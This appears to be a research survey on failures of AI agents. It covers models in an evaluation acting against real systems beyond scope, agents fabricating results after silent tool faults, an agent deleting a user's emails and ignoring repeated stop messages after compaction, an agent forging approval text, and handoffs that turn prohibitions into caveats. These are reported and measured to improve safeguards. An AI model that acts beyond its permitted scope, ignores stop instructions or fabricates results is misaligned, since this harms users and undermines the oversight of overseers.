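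Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and to a misconfiguration that neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that no prompt stated which systems were in scope. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that, in the evaluation it discusses most fully, the instructions did include the target's internal addresses. This is consistent with Anthropic's report, because listing the target's addresses does not rule out other systems. The fictional company's name in that evaluation also happened to match a real web domain.

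The models could have noticed that something was wrong, because they came across genuine security certificates, protection against automated sign-ups on a public website, and the names of real companies. But some clues pointed the other way. One model found that a well-known public storage area was missing and that some replies came back implausibly fast.

Each model handled the clues differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation and never tested the idea systematically. An internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens on tests, concluded it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and stopped much later when it recognised a real company.

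In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It revised this conclusion in September after finding a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers had shown the tool results from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time and without the surrounding context, to separate instances of the same model. These instances classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The corresponding figures for the research model while it was testing its surroundings were 66% and 31%.

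The comparison is uneven because the separate instances were asked a direct question, while the model in the run was working on a different task. The model in the run had also been falsely told that there was no internet access, and the separate instances had not. Some of the gap between them is therefore due to the false prompt, which a model has good reason to trust more than a stray clue.

Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts give stronger evidence because they change one thing and restart the same model from the same point. Adding signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised from about 11% to 88% the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%, so the information appeared in the model's reasoning without changing its action. Adding one unambiguous line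 that identified the host as live on the public internet made the model abandon its original plan in every rerun, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Mythos 5 was also more likely to stop when a reminder was recent. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and the model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest item in the context, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. The research model's trouble began when the environment automatically shut down its target after 24 hours. In reruns where the instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of finding the target gone.

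Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, but still says the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Both explanations fit the evidence. The false prompt and the open connection created the situation, and it continued because the model did not use the clues it had.

Neither company says what the misunderstanding was, so it is unclear which of them expected the connection to be off. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. It is also unclear what Mythos 5 "believed". Anthropic regrets having inferred this in July from the model's written reasoning, and regards its later measurements of the model's internal activity as weak evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

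### Tools that fail without an error message

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in ordinary products when a tool returns a wrong result that looks right. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice these errors. The study used 24 multi-step tasks from an established benchmark, in areas such as file management, share trading and travel booking, and placed a software layer between the agent and its tools. In most trials, this layer introduced one fault, after which everything worked normally.

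Three of the faults produced an explicit error because the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected an argument as if someone had renamed it. In the fourth, the call succeeded without an error, but the layer changed the result while keeping its format, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60%, replacing a field or dropping an item from a list. Six models ran 1,920 trials in all. A separate model then read the tool call, the result and the agent's next words, without knowing whether a fault had occurred, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

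| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

Agents reported a problem in about a quarter of the trials in which the tool had worked (last row), so some of the 58.8% in the row above are probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. Scores for the three explicit errors were within a point of one another, although these errors call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of the result.

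However, an agent can detect a wrong value only if it conflicts with something else the agent knows, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that was longer a moment ago. If a share price is off by 20% and the context holds no other price, the agent may have no reason to suspect an error, however carefully it reads. Nobody has calculated how many of the silent faults were detectable, so the 41% that agents missed does not separate faults they could not have detected from faults they had the information to detect.

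Agents reached the same final state after a silent fault about as often as two fault-free runs agreed (60.4% against 63.3%). This is only weakly reassuring, because the measure covers changes to files, bookings and accounts but not what the agent told the user. The detection figures are also limited, because an agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it counts as having missed it, and because the models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer the strongest available.

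Other experiments suggest that the form of a failure affects whether an agent reports it honestly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents mostly admitted failure when a tool refused outright, such as by denying permission, but made up answers in up to 38% of cases when it returned partial data. The fabrication began when the agent first saw the faulty data and accepted it, before any retry. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, uses the term "silent amplification" for cases where an agent treats partial output as complete and so turns a tool limitation that does little harm on its own into a serious error.

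Instructions can help, but their effect varies. Kraishan added a line asking two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this hardly improved detection. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, and adding one sentence that named a failure state cut this rate about tenfold. The results probably differ because Kraishan's line asked the agent to find an error without giving it any further evidence, whereas the other sentence gave the agent an accepted way to report that it had no value.

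*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) supports this reading, because it tested evidence and permission together. Its orchestration layer checks results against rules that correct data must satisfy. For example, orders from Spain plus orders from everywhere else must equal total orders. After a warning from a check, agents still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. Adding a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, but the same prompt had no effect without the evidence. The method prevents wrong answers by withholding them. When a quarter of cases had faults, the guarded system answered only 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

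### Which faults a better model could repair

A better model can do more with the information it still has and, if the harness allows it, keep better records, but it cannot recover information that no longer exists anywhere within its reach. With the Standard harness, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. ARC Prize singles out the precision of Astra's notes, which used a compact notation the model created itself. Astra may also play better, so the notes may not explain the whole gain. Even so, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by at least another 36 points.

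A model can correct false information on its own only when something in its context contradicts it. A stronger model may think of more tests, but every result reaches it through layers that could also be faulty. If a false statement agrees with everything else in the context, the reasonable conclusion is that it is true, and another layer has to supply the correction. For the evaluations, Anthropic lists two such measures: checking every route to the internet before a run and monitoring the logs during it.

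Failing to use available information is the fault that a better model should be able to fix by itself, because it needs no further information. But longer reasoning does not guarantee a fix. In Kraishan's experiment, models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their counterparts from the same families, although they changed their next step more often. The experiment compared only three pairs of models, and the result was clearest in one of them.

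Changes in training may have a larger effect. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 evaluation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both newer models took the action only after writing that the environment was simulated. This was true in the copy, so the 30% may include correct inferences as well as ignored evidence.

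## What happens to a user's constraints when an agent's history is shortened?

A model can lose information when compaction replaces its older history with a summary. If a user gave an instruction only once, in the conversation, the agent usually can't follow it afterwards unless the summary includes it. Constraints such as "show me the draft before you send it" are especially easy to lose, because an agent can finish the task without them.

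### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure, which they ran in the open-source coding agent OpenCode:

1. After each of the model's turns, the orchestration layer compares the number of tokens in use with a limit. Most products set the limit at 90 to 95% of the context the model can take.
2. At the limit, the orchestration layer sends a message asking for a summary of the work so far. The model that is doing the task normally writes it, although a developer can assign a cheaper model.
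3. The orchestration layer discards the history and starts a fresh context with the system message, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Some products also keep the latest turns or the current files word for word, or clear old tool results. In OpenCode, the orchestration layer reinserts the developer's system message but not the user's first message, so the contents of that first message are kept only if the summary repeats them.

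In experiments reported in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summarising shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. The length of a summary hardly depended on the length of the history. In one setting, a model used 672 tokens to summarise a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 tokens to summarise one of 100,000.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had deleted emails from her inbox without permission. She ran the agent on a Mac mini and could message it from her phone. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same routine had worked on a small test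 inbox for weeks.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of her conversation with the agent. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept deleting, so she ran to the computer and ended its processes by hand.

Yue says that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that compaction lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to her. She was not certain of the full cause. Windows Central reports that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed some.

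The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had broken it, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This is only weak evidence against her explanation, because she had just repeated the rule in her question. Losing the original instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored messages only a minute or two old. Those messages may not have reached the model while it was working. Commenters cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but none of her messages was just that word.

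Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. The test inbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and compaction took place at 100,000 tokens. The deletion tool required no separate approval. They produced 20 compacted histories and continued each one five times with phrases such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

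No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the constraint. Agents deleted emails in 37% of the continuations whose summary omitted the constraint and 8% of those whose summary kept it. The 100 continuations share 20 summaries, so the effective sample is smaller than 100, but the experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible.

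Restating the constraint in the user's next message reduced the number of continuations with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote text resembling the user's approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

### Does losing a rule lead to forbidden actions?

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, studied this question in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did harmless work before receiving a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field. The main experiment had nine tasks and 1,323 episodes.

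With the full history in context, no model broke its rule. After the history was compacted once, the agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When Chen gave the agents no rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

Whether agents broke a rule depended mostly on whether the summary included it. They never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 38% of those it left out. These figures include episodes in which Chen deliberately steered the summary towards omitting the rule, but a smaller check on compacted episodes found almost the same rates.

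A test on GLM-5.1 gives more direct evidence because Chen changed only the summary. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it. The violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, but the difference is large. A developer who switches to a cheaper summary model may therefore change how safely the agent behaves, even though the model that chooses the actions stays the same.

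The effect was much stronger for rules that a model could not have learned in training. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit or an approved server region, and by 6 points for widely shared norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse requests to break these norms even without an instruction, so a safety test that uses only such requests would miss most of the problem.

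Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably raised the headline violation rate. With a 300-word limit, the summaries kept 88% of the rules and agents violated 7%, while with a 15-word limit they kept 23% and agents violated 28%. Chen also designed the scenarios so that every rule became relevant soon after compaction, which may be rare in ordinary work.

### How many constraints survive?

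Wang and colleagues measured whether constraints survive on a larger scale. They wrote 15 constraints of the kind a user might add to any task, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder". They inserted each one into 50 long histories, giving 750 instances for each compaction method in each of three settings (chat, tool use and online research). They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the constraint was still present after compaction, and its judgments matched a human's in all 50 cases they checked.

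The average survival rate was 17%, the figure that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) later cites. It is the unweighted average of 24 results, which cover eight methods in three settings and range from 0% to 98%. One method keeps only the last five turns, and another deletes individual words that a small model rates as unimportant. Without these two, which don't use a language model to write a summary, the average is about 23%.

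The best result came from GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's summary prompt, which includes a section for constraints and preferences. It kept 98% of constraints in the research setting, where each history contained only two user messages, but 6.7% in the chat setting, where each contained hundreds of user messages on many subjects. Wang and colleagues tested this model on longer histories and 300 instances, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. A prompt that mentions constraints helps in some conditions, but it does not ensure that the summary includes them.

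A constraint's position in the history also affected whether it survived. In the tool-use setting, with one model and prompt, 36% of constraints survived when they came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Marking an instruction as important helped, and so did repeating it, although the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 repeats. Users tend to state their rules at the start, which was the worst position in most of these tests.

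Artificial constraints such as "write every number as a word" might be unusually easy to lose because they have little to do with the surrounding work. Wang and colleagues therefore added 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

### Why task scores hardly change

Salle and colleagues found that compaction mostly does not make agents worse at their tasks, even though summaries lose so much. They gave agents three kinds of long task: reproducing machine-learning research, rebuilding a program from its behaviour and documentation, and training a small language model. They varied how often compaction happened by triggering it at limits from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest limit and one or two at the highest.

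The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context, did worse at reproducing research when compaction was frequent. It scored 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely filled its context, so its results are uninformative.

Shortening the history affected the rules more than the scores. In the program-rebuilding task, the user's first message set three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. Although the summary prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a rule missing from one is unlikely to return. Part of the increase may reflect which models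 compacted most often, since GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions, from which they extracted 269 constraints. The summaries kept 81%, far more than in Wang's experiments. The difference probably comes from stronger models and from constraints more closely tied to the work in hand, but nobody has tested the two sets side by side. The losses were very uneven:

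| Kind of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build, such as a feature and how it should behave | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between steps | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone, such as a file outside the scope of the task | 36.8% |

A second judge model found more losses overall, at 24.5%, but the same contrast between the first row and the other two.

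Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue. A feature request is part of the next step, whereas a ban on touching a file is not a task to complete. After compaction, an agent can also recover many feature requests by rereading the code it has written, but the code does not show that the user wanted to review each step. By the data processing inequality, the agent cannot recover an omitted instruction from the summary alone, and the project's files often do not record the user's constraints.

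Benchmarks of this kind set a fixed goal, keep the agent's files and mostly grade the finished product, so an agent can lose a rule and still score well. An agent that downloads forbidden source code may even score better. When Salle and colleagues counted rule-breaking runs as zero, scores fell as the number of compactions rose. That trend is hard to interpret, though, because runs with more compactions are also longer and give the agent more chances to break a rule.

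Findings conflict on how often a lost rule leads to a violation. Salle and colleagues followed each rule from one compaction to the next in the program-rebuilding task. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the summary had omitted and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the real sessions, the rates were 29% and 19% among constraints that became relevant again, which is also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly cheated before its first compaction, so forgetting cannot explain most of its cheating.

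Chen's rate of 38% is much higher largely because every episode in that experiment ended with a request to break the constraint. In the real sessions, half of the omitted constraints never became relevant again. Together, the studies suggest that compaction often removes constraints and that an agent is then much more likely to comply with a request to break one. Nobody has established how often this causes harm in everyday use.

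### Fading without deletion

An agent might also stop following an instruction that is still in its context because a lot of text has accumulated since. If so, keeping the full history would not solve the problem. In Chen's test, GLM-5.1 followed every rule in an uncompacted history, but this is limited evidence against that explanation because the history was only 5,900 tokens long.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested longer conversations of up to about 35,000 tokens without deleting any history. In 4,416 trials, 12 models read a file with eight formatting rules and then worked through a scripted software fault. At a set point between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a detailed report, in which the model could break any of the rules.

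Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. Over the same period, it always followed a rule to include an incident number. Gamage had separate results for each rule in three other models. Prohibitions also failed more often than requirements in two of them, while the third, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke any rule. Failures depended more on the amount of text than on the number of turns, and repeating the rules in time restored compliance.

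Requirements may last longer than bans because the model's own answers repeat them. Each answer with an incident number is an example for the next, while an answer without bullet points doesn't mention the ban on them. This is only a possible explanation, and the rules were harmless stand-ins. Gamage leaves open whether rules about passwords or customer data fade at the same rate.

To distinguish fading from deletion, Wang and colleagues tested the same constraints with the full history, after compaction, and with the constraint added again after the summary. The table shows how often models followed the constraint in the tool-use setting. In the first three rows, the model chose between two answers. In the last row, the model wrote freely and could call tools, and the test covered only six of the 15 constraints.

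| Model | Full history, no constraint | Full history, constraint at the start | After compaction | Constraint added after the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, writing freely | 27.8% | 73.4% | 31.8% | 99.7% |

Constraints can fade in a long history without being deleted. For Qwen3 and Gemma-4-E4B, a constraint at the start of 100,000 tokens had almost no effect. These models did better after compaction, presumably because a constraint that survived was now part of a short text. Compaction can also weaken constraints by deleting them. When gpt-oss-120b could write freely, it followed the constraint in 73.4% of cases with the full history and in 31.8% after compaction, close to the rate without any constraint.

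How much each of the two causes contributes depends on the model and the test. A poor summary can do more harm to a model that uses long contexts well, because a model that uses them badly may have stopped following the instruction before compaction begins. In all four rows, however, adding the constraint again after the summary raised compliance above 98%, so the models could follow the constraint but needed it nearby.

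### Storing constraints separately

A simple change is to ask more firmly for the summary to include the user's constraints. When Wang and colleagues added such a request, the share of constraints that survived in the chat setting rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another, so most were still lost.

Storing constraints separately works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and record any instruction that seemed meant to last. The orchestration layer kept this list outside the conversation and added it after each summary, so the model writing the summary could not shorten it. The list contained 90 to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading all the user messages in a history took at most 13 seconds on average.

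Chen tested a similar method, called constraint pinning, in which the orchestration layer reinserts the exact words of a rule after every compaction. The rules took up about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. Agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history, so pinning did not make them refuse more.

These results come from favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues tested compliance immediately after adding the list, before compliance had time to fade. Gamage's results suggest that an orchestration layer should also repeat the constraints during long stretches between compactions. Chen's method needs a rule that can be quoted, so it doesn't cover expectations the user never stated.

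A stored list can also include rules the user never intended or has since withdrawn. Wang and colleagues measured how many constraints their extractor caught, but not how many passing remarks it turned into permanent rules. Their procedure adds new constraints and removes duplicates, but it has no step for removing a constraint the user has withdrawn. For example, "Don't act until I tell you to" should stop applying to a deletion once the user approves that deletion. The orchestration layer would have to confirm that the approval came from the user and update the list.

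Rules known in advance can go in the system message. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was there, compared with increases of 50 points when it was in a user message and 45 when it was in a memory entry. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file, and Tom's Hardware describes such files as surviving compaction. The file stays on disk, but it helps the model only if the orchestration layer reloads it or the agent opens it. Even then, a model can break a constraint that is in its context, as the 13 failures in the recreated inbox show, unless software outside the model blocks the action.

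### Placeholders and saved histories

Tool results often take up most of an agent's context, so an orchestration layer can save space by removing them and leaving the conversation unchanged. Salle and colleagues' version keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of tool results and replaces older ones with a short note that the content has been cleared, but keeps the tool's name and arguments. If the context still fills up, the layer then applies ordinary compaction. Task scores stayed close to those with compaction alone. In an earlier experiment by Lindenbauer and colleagues on shorter software tasks, agents solved as many problems with placeholders as with summaries, at a lower cost.

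Whether a user's constraints survive depends on whether shortening the history removes the user's words. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* takes the earlier experiment, together with the loss of constraints in summaries, as a sign that the loss comes from rewriting the history rather than shortening it. The earlier experiment doesn't support this, because both methods it tested kept the original task description and so could not have lost the rules in it. In Wang's experiments, keeping only the last five turns rewrote nothing, yet it preserved almost none of the inserted constraints. Replacing tool results with placeholders leaves the user's words in place, which should protect constraints until a full compaction becomes necessary, but neither experiment measured this directly.

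The orchestration layer can keep a copy of a user's constraints by saving the complete history to a file before compaction. Salle and colleagues tested this by saving every message and tool result and naming the file in the summary. When agents reproduced research, this made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The experiment measured only task scores, so it does not show whether agents recovered any constraints from the file.

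Salle and colleagues did not establish why the file failed to help, but two reasons are likely. The agents could already reread their own work, so the file added little that the task required. The file was also as long as the history that had just overflowed, so an agent that read all of it would soon need another compaction. Constraints are a further difficulty because an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it searches. A summary that omits "don't delete anything yet" can look complete, which leaves the agent no reason to open the file.

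## What is lost when one agent hands work to another?

In a *handoff*, one agent passes a task and selected context to another agent. Unlike an agent whose history has been compacted, the receiving agent never had the full history. Suppose the email assistant asks a subagent to summarize the Project X emails. If the assistant omits the user's constraint on budget figures from its instructions, the subagent cannot follow that constraint, even though the user's words are still in the assistant's context.

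### Why systems split work

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, finds that splitting a task among agents is the main way the field has moved beyond a single agent loop. Of the 584 papers it classes under execution and recovery, 338 are about coordinating several agents.

One reason to split work between agents is to save space in the main agent's context. *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek et al., 2026) describes a harness that lets language models control a robot arm. A subagent may have to look at the scene, choose a grip and adjust it many times to pick up one object. Those attempts stay in the subagent's context, so the main agent can plan the next step without reading them.

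Splitting work between agents can also restrict what each one can do. In *Mozi* (2026), a drug-discovery system, every worker has its own context, and ordinary code limits the tools it can call, so the limit doesn't depend on the worker following a prompt.

### The brief and the report

The delegating agent sends the subagent a *brief*, and the subagent sends back a *report*. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent never acts on the outside world itself. It has one tool for delegating a task, with the context it selects, and another for ending the run. Each delegation returns a short summary of the result, any relevant files, and any error messages.

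Lee and colleagues express the exchange as a formula. Let H be the main agent's history before handoff i, g the brief, h the subagent's own history and ρ(h) the report. Then

H(i+1) = H(i) ⊕ (g, ρ(h)),

where ⊕ means "with the following added at the end". However long the subagent works, the main agent's history grows only by the brief and the report. By the data processing inequality, the main agent cannot know more about the subagent's work than the report and any shared files contain.

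The subagent's view is just as limited. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) used their experiment's prompts to tell the main agent that it would see only the subagent's report, "not what it saw or did", and to tell the subagent that the main agent would receive only that report.

The first agent therefore loses several checks it could have made by doing the work itself. If the report mentions no problems, the subagent may have looked everywhere and found none, or it may have stopped early. In the email example, an agent that ran the search itself might have wondered why exactly ten emails came back, but an agent that receives only a finished summary doesn't have that clue.

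Shared files and images can restore some of the lost information. A coding agent can open the files that a subagent changed and run the tests, and each report in RobotUse includes a current image of the scene. The first agent can compare this evidence with the subagent's account, although a finished file rarely shows which sources the subagent skipped or which instruction it never received.

### Facts that never reach the deciding agent

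Li and Wang measured what is lost in handoffs using a simulated bank, where an agent checks customers for signs of money laundering. They generated 100 tasks from five scenarios and wrote ten policy rules that a program could check. Each task ran in three designs with the same tools and policy text. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, intake, research and decision stages ran in sequence, and each passed only a summary to the next. In the third, a main agent delegated work to subagents with limited tools.

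The table covers tasks in which a fact had to cross two boundaries in the divided designs to reach the agent that needed it. It shows how many of the relevant facts discovered by an agent were missing from the handoffs.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Main agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

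The zeros for the single agent are true by definition, because it has no boundary at which to lose a fact. They do not show that it used the facts well. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main experiment completed the task within policy and made the right decision about whether to refer the case upwards. The difference between the two models is more informative. Li and Wang attribute it to better handoff summaries from gpt-4.1-mini, which suggests that losses of this size are not inevitable when work is divided.

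Splitting the work among agents helped the weaker model find information but made it worse at passing that information on. The main agent with subagents found relevant facts in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for the single agent, probably because delegation led to more specific questions. In the two-boundary tasks, only four of the 26 facts it found remained after the handoffs, while the single agent kept all 16 of its facts.

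Two of the scenarios show why a rule such as "refer the case if in doubt" would not solve the problem. In one, the customer's company has a hidden owner whom the bank must screen. When that fact was left out, nobody screened the owner and a risky case went through. In the other, the customer has the same name as a politically exposed person (someone whose public position calls for extra checks) but a different date of birth and nationality. When those details were left out, the deciding agent referred an innocent customer for investigation. In both cases, one agent left out the information and a different agent broke the policy.

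The program searched each handoff for particular strings, so it may have counted some paraphrased facts as lost. Li and Wang did not test the largest models or try better instructions for writing the handoff.

### From a prohibition to a consideration

A fact can also reach the next agent without its original force. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied conditions that forbid an action until someone resolves them, such as a missing approval. They describe each condition with four fields:

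- the stop status, which marks the action as forbidden for now;
- the prerequisite, which is what has to happen first;
- the owner, who has the authority to resolve the matter;
- the fallback, which is what the agent may do in the meantime.

In one example, the task is to send a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline. Company policy requires security approval before anyone shares the summary externally, and that approval is missing. A reviewing agent with access to the full record recognises this, and its finding amounts to "stop, because security approval is missing; request approval instead".

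A second model then writes the handoff. It describes the approval as a formality for later that should not cause a missed deadline, and tells the third agent to send the summary. The third agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send action anyway.

Nobody granted approval. The handoff still mentions the approval requirement, so a check for that mention would find nothing wrong. But the stop status is gone, and the text now allows approval to come after sending instead of before. The last agent only has to decide whether it may send the summary now, and the handoff wrongly suggests that it may.

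Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials of this kind with six model configurations. In every trial the reviewing agent had correctly identified the condition, so any loss happened later. The last agent received the handoff and a list of possible actions, but not the full policy record. Some handoffs passed on the four fields unchanged, as a control. In the others, a model rewrote the condition in one of five ways. The table gives the main variants. A condition has "lost its force" if the handoff omits it, postpones it, turns it into a caveat or leaves out details needed to act on it.

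| Change to the condition | Lost its force | Forbidden action followed |
|---|---|---|
| None: the four fields passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compression: several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression in a format designed to keep the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan assimilation: a stop becomes an adjustment to the existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence: repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
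| Convergence: an appeal to consensus | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Ownership deferral: a later agent has to sort out the approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution: a past case stands in for current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Compression weakened the most conditions, but ownership deferral led to forbidden actions about twice as often. In one example of deferral, the handoff contains a note that looks like an authorisation and assigns nobody the duty to obtain approval. That may explain the difference, since the next agent sees no prohibition and also appears to have permission.

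Some of these rates reflect pressure built into the experiment. In a separate comparison with 48 trials per setup, however, two rounds of summarising weakened every condition even without an added appeal to consensus, and a forbidden action followed in 54.2% of trials. After a single light summary, 25% of conditions were weakened and no forbidden action followed.

Restoring the fields one at a time showed which ones mattered to the last agent. With none restored, it took the forbidden action in 81.2% of trials. Adding only the prerequisite reduced this to 73.4%, adding only the owner to 21.9%, and adding only the fallback to 10.9%. Adding the stop status alone reduced it to zero. Naming the missing approval hardly helped unless the handoff also made clear that the action had to wait.

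The forbidden-action rates depend heavily on the last agent's instructions. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it from acting. In another test, they used the same weakened handoffs but asked it to check for authorisation first, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The check did not repair the handoffs, so another agent that relied on them without checking would face the same risk.

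Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning took the forbidden action in 58.3% of trials, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. All the tasks were synthetic, with a short list of possible actions, so the rates do not show how often this happens in real offices.

### Never obtained, not passed on, or not followed

When a subagent gets something wrong, the cause may lie before, during or after the handoff. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities in an experiment where seven models built working agents for a simulated business customer. In the researchers' own harness, a main agent interviews the customer and delegates the programming to a subagent. The subagent receives two free-text inputs, one for the task and one for the context. Each call starts a new conversation, but files in the shared workspace remain.

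Most lost context is hard to count because nobody can list everything a programmer might have needed. Exact field names are an exception, because a name either appears in the code or doesn't. A program that reads an attached document, for example, must look for it under the right name, here "file_data". Srivastava and colleagues checked 292 builds for faults in such names and traced each fault to its cause. The last column of the table gives the remedy that seems to fit each cause.

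| Cause | Faults | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent never obtained the name from the customer | 19 | Better questions to the customer |
| The main agent had the name but did not pass it on | 29 | A fuller brief, or the specification as a shared file |
| The subagent received the name but did not use it correctly | 6 | A better coding model, or tests of the code |

In one build, the main agent had the name of the field containing the document text but told the subagent that the text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed three plausible names, all wrong, so the finished program never read the contracts it was supposed to review. In that task, builds that lost information in a handoff scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

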